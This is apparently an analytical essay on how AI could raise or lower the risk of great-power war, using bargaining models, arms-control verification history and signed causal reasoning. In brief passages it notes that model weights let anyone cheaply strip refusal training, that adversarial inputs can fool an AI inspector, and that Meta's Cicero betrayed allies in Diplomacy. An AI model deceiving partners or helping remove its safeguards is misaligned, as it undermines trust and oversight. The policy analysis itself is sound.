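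Better self-knowledge has the opposite effect. Suppose winning is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 to each side, independently of its value to the other. If neither side knows its own value, both act on the average of 5, and the probability of peace is 0.286. If each side learns its value, there is a 75% chance that at least one finds that winning is worth nothing and gives in at once. In the remaining 25% of cases, both know that winning is worth 10, and the probability of peace is only 2/12, or about 0.167. The overall probability of peace is therefore 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.167 = 0.792. It rises because only one government has to give in to end the confrontation, even though the information makes some governments more stubborn and others less so.

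Sorokin and Winter prove that the result holds much more generally for two sides that start out alike. The table shows their figures for a benefit that is equally likely to take any value between zero and a maximum. The last column follows from the other two.

| Maximum benefit | Probability of peace, no information | Probability of peace, full information | Fall in the risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
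| 1 | 0.800 | 0.873 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.792 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.533 | 35% |

Full information raises the probability of peace most when the stakes are high, but it reduces the risk of disaster by a little over a third in every row.

AI could improve self-knowledge and raise the stakes at the same time. It could help a government work out what an island or a strait would be worth after the costs of taking and holding it. But if leaders believe that the winner of an AI race will gain lasting supremacy, the prize becomes larger. In the table, two uninformed sides competing for a prize worth at most 1 have a 0.800 probability of peace. Two fully informed sides competing for a prize worth at most 2 have a probability of 0.792, so doubling the maximum prize cancels the whole benefit of perfect self-knowledge.

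The model also implies that measures such as hotlines and early warning leave the probability of peace unchanged if they only make each step of escalation less dangerous, because both sides respond by escalating further. Sorokin and Winter accept that such measures may help in ways the model leaves out.

Great powers are unlikely to gain self-knowledge at the same pace. If two sides start out equally well informed and one learns slightly more, peace becomes more likely, but only by about half as much as if both had learned. If they start out unequal, the effect can reverse. In Sorokin and Winter's example, one side knows exactly what winning is worth to it, while the other knows little more than the average. The poorly informed side gives in almost immediately against most opponents, so the probability of peace is above 0.9999. As it learns more, it holds out longer, and the probability falls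 to 0.873 when both sides are fully informed. The near-certain peace depended on one side regularly backing down, which a great power might not accept for long.

These results apply only when the value of winning to one side reveals nothing about its value to the other. That might be roughly true when the stake is national prestige, but not when the value depends on a question that matters to both sides, such as how much economic power a lead in AI would bring. The model also begins after a confrontation has started. Because information raises both sides' expected payoffs, it might make governments more willing to enter confrontations. As with uncrewed aircraft, more confrontations could cancel out the lower risk in each.

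### Knowing one's own strength

Learning about one's own military strength can be more dangerous than learning about the stakes, because it changes which deals a state will accept. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a crisis in which one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to another. The receiving state can first spend resources to find out how well it would do in a war, for example through secret exercises or weapons tests. The state making the offer does not know whether its rival has done so.

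If checking its own strength would take too many resources, the second state won't do it, and neither state has private information. The first state offers what war would be worth to the second on average, and the second accepts. But that offer gives the second state the strongest reason to check, because it is almost indifferent between accepting and fighting. If checking takes fewer resources, the second state will sometimes do it, discover that it is stronger than expected and go to war. If checking takes very few resources, the first state can assume that its rival has checked, and may make a more generous offer to avoid a war.

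The table applies the formulas of Gibilisco and colleagues to one case. Each state expects to win half the time and to lose a fifth of the stake in the fighting. The second state could discover that war is worth anything from 10% to 50% of the stake to it. Half of this uncertainty is about its odds of winning, and half is about its losses in the fighting.

| Cost of checking (share of the stake) | Chance of war |
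|---|---|
| More than 5% | 0% |
| 4% | 31% |
| 2% | 26% |
| Less than 0.5% | 17% |

AI that simulated battles and found flaws in an army's plans would lower the cost of checking. In this example, lowering the cost from 6% of the stake to 4% would raise the chance of war from zero to 31%, but lowering it further, to below 0.5%, would reduce the chance to 17%. Real armies already hold secret exercises, so the cost is probably not high enough to stop them from checking, and AI could either raise or lower the risk of war. When uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, learning can instead prevent a war, because a state that finds it is weaker than it thought may accept a poor offer it would otherwise have refused.

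Knowledge is safer when both sides share it. Gibilisco and colleagues cite research by Tchaouchev on the spread of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century. Uncertainty about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict at first, but conflict declined after later battles showed everyone what cannons could do. Governments may be learning in a similar way by watching AI-guided drones in Ukraine, though neither Russia nor Ukraine is using the best systems that the United States or China keeps secret.

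### Keeping rivals guessing

States also create uncertainty on purpose. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) presents models in which two states start with no private information and build up their forces before they bargain. Each has a reason to keep the other uncertain of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. The earlier example of two states dividing $100 suggests why. If war is worth $30 to one state and its rival knows this, the rival needs to offer only a little more than $30. If the rival thinks war might be worth $45 to that state, it may offer $45 to be safe.

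AI would therefore have to keep up with rivals who are trying to defeat it. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* (2021), an essay about AI systems that make forecasts for governments, cites the satellite study but argues that better prediction probably would not reduce private information in the long run. States might respond with new forms of secrecy, as they turned to hacking after satellites made the physical world easier to observe. The essay predicts that AI will reduce private information when a great power faces a weaker state, but will make little difference between two great powers. Even the weaker state might not be safer, because if it could not make its behaviour unpredictable, a great power could attack it with smaller losses.

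Early and Gartzke's evidence points the other way, since they found the strongest effect where both states had satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to hide their forces and ample money to do so. Which view is right about AI probably depends on how easily states can hide what decides wars. Tank divisions and airfields are hard to hide, but a state can keep a new algorithm secret until it uses it. AI might therefore reveal much about traditional forces and still leave two great powers unsure which would win.

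### When knowing more makes a state worse off

Access to better information can harm a state even when the information is correct. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, describe a game between an attacker and a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. The table shows the value of each outcome, first to the defender and then to the attacker.

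| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker that cannot tell which type of defender it faces does best with a minor attack, which gives it an average payoff of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for a major attack and 1 for no attack. The defender then receives 2.

Now suppose the defender has an AI adviser that knows how strong the defender is and can prove it to the attacker. When the defender is strong, the adviser provides the proof and the attacker stays away. But the attacker then knows that a defender that offers no proof is weak, and launches a major attack. The defender receives 3 when strong and −10 when weak, an average of −3.5. It would do better if it could commit the adviser to silence, but the attacker would not believe such a promise, because a strong defender gains by breaking it.

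The adviser halves the number of attacks in this game but makes every remaining attack a major one. If only a major attack would kill enough people to count as a great-power war, the chance of such a war rises from zero to 50%. Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to prove that this can happen, so the game doesn't show how often it would. Khrushchev's position was similar in one respect, since his claims of missile strength could impress the United States only while it could not check them.

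These models also leave out leaders who can gain from a war that harms their country. A reader's comment on *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* gives the example of a dictator who starts a war to suppress dissent at home. He could benefit even from losing, so an accurate forecast of defeat would not stop him.

Forecasts might restrain such leaders more if citizens could see them too, though the essay warns that politicians could also use AI to manipulate opinion. Rival parties and governments might each trust only their own systems, just as people came to distrust one another's models during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders could most easily dismiss an unwelcome forecast as propaganda if nobody could inspect the system's reasoning.

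## Could AI make agreements easier to verify and keep?

Verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised, can ease commitment problems even though better intelligence about a rival's strength does not solve them. If a state can catch its rival cheating early enough to respond, it needs less trust, and the rival gains less by cheating. AI could help with verification, and perhaps with negotiating agreements and settling disputes about them.

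In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that arms races are puzzling for the same reason as wars. Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing in advance on the outcome that an arms race would produce, yet they seldom do. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect it. But inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base.

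### The trade-off between transparency and security

A made-up example, based loosely on Coe and Vaynman's model, shows how this can prevent an agreement. Suppose a state has promised not to build a certain weapon. If it secretly tries and succeeds, it ends up $40 better off than under the agreement. If its rival catches it first, it ends up $20 worse off, and each year's attempt costs $1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding within a year, the rival must be able to detect at least 17% of unfinished attempts to make cheating unprofitable, and that share rises to 79% if the chance of success is 30%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

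The inspected state also has to be safe from its inspectors. Suppose the inspecting state prefers the agreement to war by $15. If inspections reveal secrets that raise the value of war to that state by more than $15, it will be tempted to attack, so the other state will refuse inspections. The table compares four kinds of monitoring, again with invented figures.

| Monitoring | Attempts detected | Value of other secrets revealed | Slow weapon (needs 17%) | Fast weapon (needs 79%) |
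|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 10% | $0 | No agreement | No agreement |
| Inspections at a few sites | 50% | $5 | Agreement | No agreement |
| Inspections anywhere, at any time | 95% | $25 | No agreement | No agreement |
| A device that reports only whether a limit is met | 95% | $2 | Agreement | Agreement |

The most thorough human inspections fail for both weapons because they reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a state was complying, the two states in their model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

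Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials feared what inspectors might learn. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off the 2003 war would not have happened. That may be too strong, since the US government had other reasons to want Saddam gone, but the case shows that a state can refuse inspection without having broken the rules.

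Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked the factories. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had found out, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade, but the powers kept arming in other ways and went to war in 1939.

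### What satellites made possible

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors in American factories. Eight years later the two governments signed the first SALT agreements, which needed no inspectors because satellites had become good enough to monitor compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide forces from them.

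The satellites also determined what the agreement covered. They showed missile silos but not what was inside, so the negotiators limited launchers. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. The treaty text referred only to "national technical means" because the US government did not publicly admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978. This secrecy made it harder to prove a charge of cheating in public.

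By the 1980s, both sides had intermediate-range missiles on trucks, which could move at night to evade satellites. The United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 provided for more limited inspections. One difficulty was that a Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one that looked similar. American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the permitted missile's technical details. The sensor, which needed no AI, was an early version of the device in the table's last row.

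Some critics think verification is not the main obstacle. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, and that these opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, rejects the common hope that arms control improves political relations. Coe and Vaynman's model partly answers Trachtenberg, because its states have opposed interests and still gain by avoiding the cost of arming. But the model also assumes that a state responds when it catches another state cheating. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty, but it withdrew only in 2019, and better detection would have made little difference during those five years.

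Even an agreement that governments keep may not make war less likely. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three aims that governments pursue in negotiations, and finds a defensible case that each can reduce the chance of war. Yet a limit that gives one side an advantage might also alarm the other. If AI leads to more treaties, its effect on the risk of war will depend on what they limit.

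### Reading images and sensor data

AI is already useful for finding things in large amounts of data. Since 2018, the organisation that monitors nuclear tests worldwide has used a machine-learning program called NET-VISA to find seismic events that its older software missed. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri used a neural network to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. The search took 42 minutes, and its accuracy was similar to that of human analysts, who would have needed 60 hours. Those sites were fixed and had a distinctive layout, so they were much easier to find than a missile truck in a forest.

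The most important proposal for arms control is to use AI to count mobile launchers without inspectors. If AI could do this, states could limit weapons that Cold War satellites could not monitor. Coe and Vaynman suspect that overhead images and electronic eavesdropping contributed to the growth in arms control agreements in the later twentieth century, and AI could extend that trend.

But software that can count a rival's mobile missiles might also help to destroy them. The model leaves out this danger because it treats a state's own spying as fixed and assumes that only inspections permitted by its rival can shift the military balance. One remedy would be to use only older images. Last week's images can show whether a state has 100 launchers or 150, but they are a poor guide to where the launchers are now. However, a state would have to believe that its rival wasn't also using the software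 on live images.

False alarms are another problem. If software checks 10,000 sites, one of which is in violation, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make agreements harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it complies. Human analysts would have to check the alarms and might ask for inspections to settle doubtful ones.

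### Inspectors that reveal only the answer

Cotton-Barratt suggests that AI could serve as a trusted arms inspector that examines a factory or a warhead in detail, reports whether it complies and then erases everything else. Coe and Vaynman describe the same solution with a human third party, which would avoid the trade-off completely if both sides trusted it. They explain that states don't trust such a party because it may be biased or a rival's spies may infiltrate it, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq.

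In a 2016 laboratory experiment, researchers at Princeton used a neutron beam and a set of detectors to establish whether two objects matched without recording what either looked like inside. They tested blocks of steel and aluminium, not warheads, and the method relies on physics instead of AI. No arms treaty is known to let an AI system decide whether a party has complied.

An AI inspector could handle more complicated questions than whether two objects match, such as whether a laboratory's records are consistent with vaccine research. That flexibility makes it harder to trust. The host would worry that the machine was secretly sending data to the inspecting state, and the inspecting state would worry that the host had tampered with it. Even accurate yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Seven well-chosen questions are enough to find which of 100 shelters holds a missile, because each answer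 can halve the possibilities. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand.

### Bargaining and arbitration

AI can already help people reach agreement in some settings. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study, members of the British public who discussed political questions preferred an AI mediator's summary of their common ground to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Meta's Cicero, an AI system that played the board game Diplomacy online in 2022, negotiated well enough to finish in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, though it also betrayed allies. Neither experiment involved governments or disputes that could lead to war.

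Easier drafting would help most where governments want an agreement but cannot work out the details. In the missile negotiations of the 1980s, the two sides kept arguing about inspection after they had settled which missiles to ban. AI might have searched thousands of inspection plans for one that both could accept. Easier drafting would help less where states hide their true positions to get a better deal. Fearon makes the related point that even a superintelligent mediator could not find a procedure that guarantees honest answers in every kind of collective choice, because mathematicians have proved that none exists. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

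Cotton-Barratt also imagines AI arbiters with the authority to interpret and enforce a treaty, but thinks we are a long way from being able to trust them. The nearest precedent, which involves no AI, is a rule in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If any party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites this rule as a model for automatic penalties. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the next month, but Iran, Russia and China refused to accept this as valid. An AI arbiter could decide faster and explain its decision better, but a great power could reject its ruling just as easily.

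### Checking limits on AI itself

Using AI to count missiles is much easier than verifying limits on AI. In the RAND volume, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, which covers technologies whose military and civilian versions look alike and on which both armed forces and the wider economy depend. Inspectors have to look closely to tell the versions apart, and they see a great deal in the process because the technology is used so widely.

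Nuclear technology is different because states use it in a small number of specialised plants. Inspectors who visit a power station learn little about the host's army. To check an AI model, they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it, which could expose both military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail.

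Patell and Guest divide verification into two claims that a rival would have to believe. One is that the AI systems it knows about lack some dangerous ability or will refuse to use it. The other is that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. Even the claim about known systems is hard to check, because anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply remove its training to refuse, so inspectors would have to show that nobody had altered the model since the last test. Ruling out secret systems might require counting the advanced chips in a whole country. Data centres are large and use a lot of power, so satellites can help find them, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. Engineers have proposed chips that would enforce agreed limits themselves, though in 2025 the designers thought the technology might need several more years.

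Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, rather than agree to limit AI. Military systems might run on separate networks and special hardware, or carry a digital marker. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Later they put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

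Armed forces had their own reasons to put missiles in silos, which protect them from attack. They may have no such reason to label their AI, and a state that wanted to cheat could leave the label off. Vaynman and Volpe themselves expect AI to cut the time needed to convert civilian drones for war from months to hours. The cartel could make open military programmes easier to follow, but it would help less with the hidden ones that rivals fear most.

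Agreement may be easier where the great powers fear the same third party. Fearon argues that the United States and China have a common interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists, much as the superpowers once cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. He expects the dual-use problem to be far worse this time, because the research that could produce these weapons also has enormous benefits in medicine. Such cooperation would also do little to reduce the two powers' fear of each other.

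### Can a leading state promise not to abuse its lead?

Even if nobody can verify limits on AI, the leading state might try to convince its rivals that it would not use its lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this and so remove a motive for preventive war. In their model the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival doesn't know which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then attacks or waits. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to abuse it.

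Suppose an early war would cost each side $20. Abusing the advantage would earn an aggressive leader $100 and a restrained leader nothing, and would cost the rival $60. A restrained leader then can't prove good intentions by spending money in advance. That leader would spend up to $20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive leader would spend up to $120, because avoiding the war also preserves the chance to gain $100. The aggressive leader could therefore match any amount the restrained leader was willing to spend.

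A penalty for breaking the promise can work if it is larger than the $100 gain. Both kinds of leader would then hold back, and the rival could safely wait without knowing which kind it faced. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may be unable to punish a state that dominates them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. However, a state with a decisive advantage might seize the chips first, or be so rich that it no longer cared about losing them.

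The promise is easier to believe when the rival is less sure of the danger. With the figures above, the rival should wait as long as it thinks the chance of abuse is below one third, since a one-third chance of losing $60 is as bad as a war that costs $20. Suppose it is 80% sure that a decisive advantage is possible and 80% sure that the leader would get it. If it is certain that the leader would then abuse the advantage, the overall chance of abuse is 64% and it should attack. If a signal convinces it that the leader would be only 50% likely to abuse the advantage, the overall chance falls to 32%, just low enough to prevent the war. Weak measures could therefore matter, such as training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty or giving Congress more control over first strikes.

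A restrained government may also lose an election, or become more ambitious once it has the power. This undermines signals that only show what the present leaders are like. A penalty large enough to stop an aggressive leader would still work after such a change, unless the gain from abuse had also grown. Some signals could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might convince a rival that such weapons are close.

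In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller notes that a state can reassure its rivals by leaving itself open to punishment, but that it cannot then protect itself fully. A government that hardens its data centres against sabotage makes an attack on them less attractive, but it also removes one way for a rival to hold it to its promise.

### Whether trusted tools would arrive in time

Image analysis is the most promising of the four uses because states do not need to trust the same AI. Each can run its own software on its own satellite images, as each superpower relied on its own analysts in the Cold War. An automated inspector or arbiter is harder to adopt because both sides have to trust one system, and inputs designed to mislead today's AI systems can fool them. A state that helped to build the inspector might know how to deceive it. The two sides could test the system together for years, but each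 would have a reason to hide any weakness it found.

Cotton-Barratt expects the dangers to come before the benefits. A new weapon can frighten a rival as soon as the rival believes in it, while a verification tool has to be built, adopted and trusted before it helps. Satellite verification followed this pattern. The United States used atomic bombs in 1945, recovered its first satellite photographs in 1960 and signed the SALT agreements in 1972. The superpowers survived those 27 years but came close to war over Cuba.

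Whether AI raises or lowers the risk of great-power war can depend on when trusted tools arrive. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point a year to the risk until they arrive, and removes half a point a year after that. If the tools take ten years, AI adds about five points over the first decade, and its net effect is roughly zero after twenty years. If they take five years, AI has lowered the risk by about five points after twenty years. Cotton-Barratt therefore favours speeding up work on the tools.

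Speeding up AI as a whole is a different proposal. In the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous time, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Even if Kreps is right about the uncertainty, faster progress would bring new weapons sooner as well as verification software, and it might not shorten the years rival governments need to learn to trust a shared inspector.

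## How do opposing effects combine, and why should the estimate carry a sign?

AI can bring new weapons and better verification at the same time, so its effect on the risk of war is the total of influences that raise the risk and influences that lower it. Computer scientists and epidemiologists use signed causal diagrams for problems of this kind, with arrows running from causes to effects. A plus on an arrow means that more of the cause makes the effect more likely, and a minus means that it makes the effect less likely.

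Wellman (2013), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the rules for combining arrows. The signs along a path multiply, so two minuses make a plus. Where several paths run from the same cause to the same effect, their signs add. Two pluses give a plus and two minuses give a minus, but a plus and a minus leave the sign undetermined. The sign of the total effect is therefore certain only if all the paths have the same sign. VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, prove more general versions of this result.

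| Path from AI to great-power war | Signs of the arrows | Sign of the path |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives states a clearer view of rival forces, and a clearer view prevents misjudged wars | + × − | − |
| AI makes a state fear its rival's future lead, and that fear encourages preventive attack | + × + | + |
| AI leaves leaders less time to decide, and time to decide prevents accidental wars | − × − | + |

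Two of the three paths have a positive sign, but the sign of the total is uncertain because one strong negative effect may outweigh two weak positive ones.

Even the signs in the table may be too strong. By Wellman's definition, an arrow gets a plus only if the cause never makes the effect less likely, whatever the state of everything else in the diagram. VanderWeele and Robins distinguish this condition, which concerns probabilities, from a stricter one that must hold in every case. Under the stricter condition, AI would get a plus only if there were no crisis that it would have calmed. The table's first path probably fails both conditions, because better information can start some wars and prevent others, as Gibilisco and colleagues showed with their model. The epidemiologists' guide *Causal Diagrams* explains that a path has no sign if any of its arrows lacks one.

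Liu and Wellman (2013), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, give the example of a flu shot, which makes flu less likely and pain more likely. Both flu and pain reduce well-being, so whether to have the shot depends on how bad each would be, which the signs alone don't show. Liu and Wellman also point out that an effect marked with a question mark may really vary with the circumstances, or may have a definite direction that was lost in reducing the numbers to signs. AI's effect on war could be ambiguous in either way.

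Knowing only the signs of the effects is still enough for some decisions. Wellman considers a doctor who can test for a disease, treat it, or do both, which gives eight possible strategies. The signs rule out all but three: doing nothing, treating without a test, and testing and then treating only if the result is positive. Testing and then never treating is worse than doing nothing, however common the disease, because the test itself has risks. Similarly, a safeguard that makes military AI less prone to accidents and changes nothing else lowers the risk of war, even if nobody knows the sign of AI's total effect. In practice, the safeguard may also increase the use of military AI, since armed forces will want to use a safer system more.

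### Three routes with numbers

When AI raises the risk of war in some ways and lowers it in others, the sign of the net effect depends on the size of each change. As an invented example, suppose that the annual risk of great-power war without AI is 0.5%, of which 0.3 percentage points come from misjudging a rival, 0.1 from preventive attack and 0.1 from accidents. Suppose also that AI halves the risk from misjudgment, triples the risk from preventive attack and raises the risk from accidents by a fifth.

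| Route | Annual hazard without AI | AI's multiplier | Annual hazard with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | 0.30% | 0.5 | 0.15% |
| Preventive attack | 0.10% | 3 | 0.30% |
| Accident | 0.10% | 1.2 | 0.12% |
| Total | 0.50% | 1.14 | 0.57% |

AI raises the total by 0.07 percentage points a year, or 14%, even though it halves the largest hazard. If it doubled the hazard of preventive attack instead of tripling it, the total would be 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.47%, and AI would lower the risk. AI would leave the total unchanged at 0.5% if it multiplied the hazard of preventive attack by *m*, where 0.15 + 0.1*m* + 0.12 = 0.5, so *m* = 2.3.

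Analysts who know the break-even point can work with less precise estimates. One who puts the multiplier for preventive attack at 1.2 and one who puts it at 2.0 will both conclude that AI lowers the risk. Only those whose range includes 2.3 have to leave the sign open. Liu and Wellman used a similar idea in a program that brings in numbers one variable at a time and stops as soon as the sign is clear. In random networks, the program still did about 70% of the full calculation when there were few links between variables and about 85% when there were many.

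The break-even point also depends on what causes wars in the comparison world. If misjudgement accounts for 0.35 points of the original hazard and preventive attack for 0.05, AI has to multiply the hazard from preventive attack by more than 4.1 to raise the total. Two analysts could agree about everything AI does and still disagree about the sign, because one thinks great powers mostly go to war through misjudgement and the other thinks they mostly fight to stop a rival's rise. Estimating the sign therefore depends as much on research into the causes of past wars as on research into AI.

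Few studies estimate the size of these effects. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* comes closer than most because it breaks the path from a small war to a great-power war into four quantities that multiply together: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often their involvement escalates, and how often attempts to de-escalate fail. But it offers judgements only about the direction of each change, not its size. If AI made opposing involvement 50% more common and escalation 20% more common but halved the failures of de-escalation, the combined multiplier would be 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the risk would fall by 10% even though two of the three changes increase it. According to the paper, several of its pathways also share a cause, the spread of AI capabilities, so adding them up may count the same danger twice.

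One effect can also change the size of another, as the earlier figures from Sorokin and Winter show. If the risk of disaster starts at 20%, doubling the maximum prize alone adds 13.3 percentage points, and full information alone removes 7.3. These changes sum to a rise of 6 points, but making both together raises the risk by only 0.8 points, to 20.8%.

Multiplying the risk ratios works better. The larger prize multiplies the risk by 1.67 and the information multiplies it by 0.63, which together predict a risk of about 21%, close to the true 20.8%. By Sorokin and Winter's formula, the two effects would cancel if the maximum prize rose by about 88%. A researcher who studied only the prize would correctly report a large increase in risk, and one who studied only the information would correctly report a large reduction, but neither would know the combined effect.

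### The cost of ruling out negative values

Many analysts ask only how AI could make war more likely. In the three-route example, this means that no multiplier can be below 1. The hazard from misjudgement then stays at 0.3%, and the total is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.72% instead of 0.57%. AI's apparent contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.22 points a year. If the true multiplier for preventive attack is 2, the restricted total is 0.62% and the true total is 0.47%. The restricted estimate then shows AI raising the risk from the 0.50% baseline when it actually lowers it. Better research on preventive attack and accidents would not correct this error, because it comes from leaving out AI's effect on misjudgement.

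An estimate can exclude negative values without anyone intending it. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, observes that people often implicitly treat new military technologies as threats to stability, although some uses may strengthen defences or make states less afraid of one another. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how new technologies could confuse leaders or make them overconfident, and calls the "net result" a growing risk of deterrence failure. It considers how the same technologies could add to stability only after that, though a net result should include those effects.

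The wording of a question can have the same effect. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people by 2050. The median answer was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. These answers cannot be negative, because the question doesn't count catastrophes that AI prevents. A signed estimate would compare the chance of catastrophe from any cause under rapid and slow progress. The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause, and the median for this century under rapid progress was 15%, but it left the benefits of AI for its next survey.

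In the Council on Foreign Relations questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, experts rank four futures from most stabilising to most destabilising. All four contain advanced AI, so the ranking can show which of them the experts consider most stabilising, but not whether any is safer than a world without advanced AI.

Evidence of AI's dangers will probably remain easier to find than evidence of its benefits. If AI helps to start a war, investigators will look for its part in the decision, but a government that calls off an invasion because of an accurate forecast may never admit that it had planned one. There is also an opposite bias, because companies that sell military AI and ministries that buy it have reasons to emphasise the benefits. Letting the estimate be positive or negative doesn't remove these biases, but it allows any evidence of a benefit to count.

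### A tenfold rise or a tenfold fall

Cotton-Barratt argues that AI's effect on the risk of war can be alarming even to someone who, before looking at the details, thinks AI is as likely to cut the risk tenfold as to raise it tenfold. The risk in any one year is already fairly low, so Cotton-Barratt regards a large cut as nice to have, while a large rise could be catastrophic.

From a baseline of 0.5% a year, a tenfold rise gives 5% and a tenfold fall gives 0.05%. The average of the two is 2.525%, about five times the baseline, even though the median effect, measured in multiples, is no change. The average is higher only because the rise adds 4.5 percentage points while the fall removes 0.45.

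If AI is equally likely to multiply or divide the hazard by *k*, the average hazard is (*k* + 1/*k*)/2 times the baseline. How alarming that is depends on *k*. The average is 5.05 times the baseline for a factor of ten, 1.67 for a factor of three and only 1.25 for a factor of two. If the odds are unequal, the average falls below the baseline only when the chance of the *k*-fold rise is less than 1/(*k* + 1), which is one in eleven for a factor of ten and one in three for a factor of two.

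The period matters too, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Over 25 years the baseline risk is 11.8%. A tenfold hazard makes it 72.3% and a tenth of the hazard makes it 1.2%, so the average is 36.8%, or about three times the baseline instead of five. (Compounding the average hazard of 2.525% would give 47%, which is wrong. The world has either the high hazard or the low one throughout, so the averaging has to come last.)

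Over a long enough period, the result reverses. Let *s* be the chance that the comparison world gets through the period without a great-power war, so that the baseline risk is 1 − *s*. If AI multiplies the hazard by ten, the chance of no war becomes *s*¹⁰, and if AI divides it by ten, the chance becomes the tenth root of *s*. The average risk is above the baseline as long as

(*s*¹⁰ + ¹⁰√*s*) / 2 < *s*.

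A tenfold increase in the hazard and a tenfold cut change the risk of war by equal amounts when *s*, the baseline chance of avoiding war, is about 0.463, which means a baseline risk of about 54%. The increase then takes the risk to almost 100% and the cut takes it to about 7%, a change of about 46 points in each direction. When the baseline risk is above 54%, the cut lowers the risk by more than the increase raises it, so an equal chance of either lowers the expected risk.

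At 0.5% a year, the baseline risk takes a little over 150 years to reach 54%, so the reversal hardly matters for a forecast to 2050. At 2% a year, the rate over the past five centuries, it takes about 38 years. Over 77 years, that rate gives a risk of about 80%, while the average of the two cases is only 57%. People who already expect a great-power war therefore have the least reason to worry about Cotton-Barratt's gamble.

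The argument is also weak because its result depends on assuming, before looking at any evidence, that beliefs are symmetric in multiples. If they are symmetric in percentage points instead, the average hazard doesn't rise. For example, if AI is equally likely to lower the hazard from 0.5% to 0.05% or to raise it by the same amount, to 0.95%, the average is still 0.5%.

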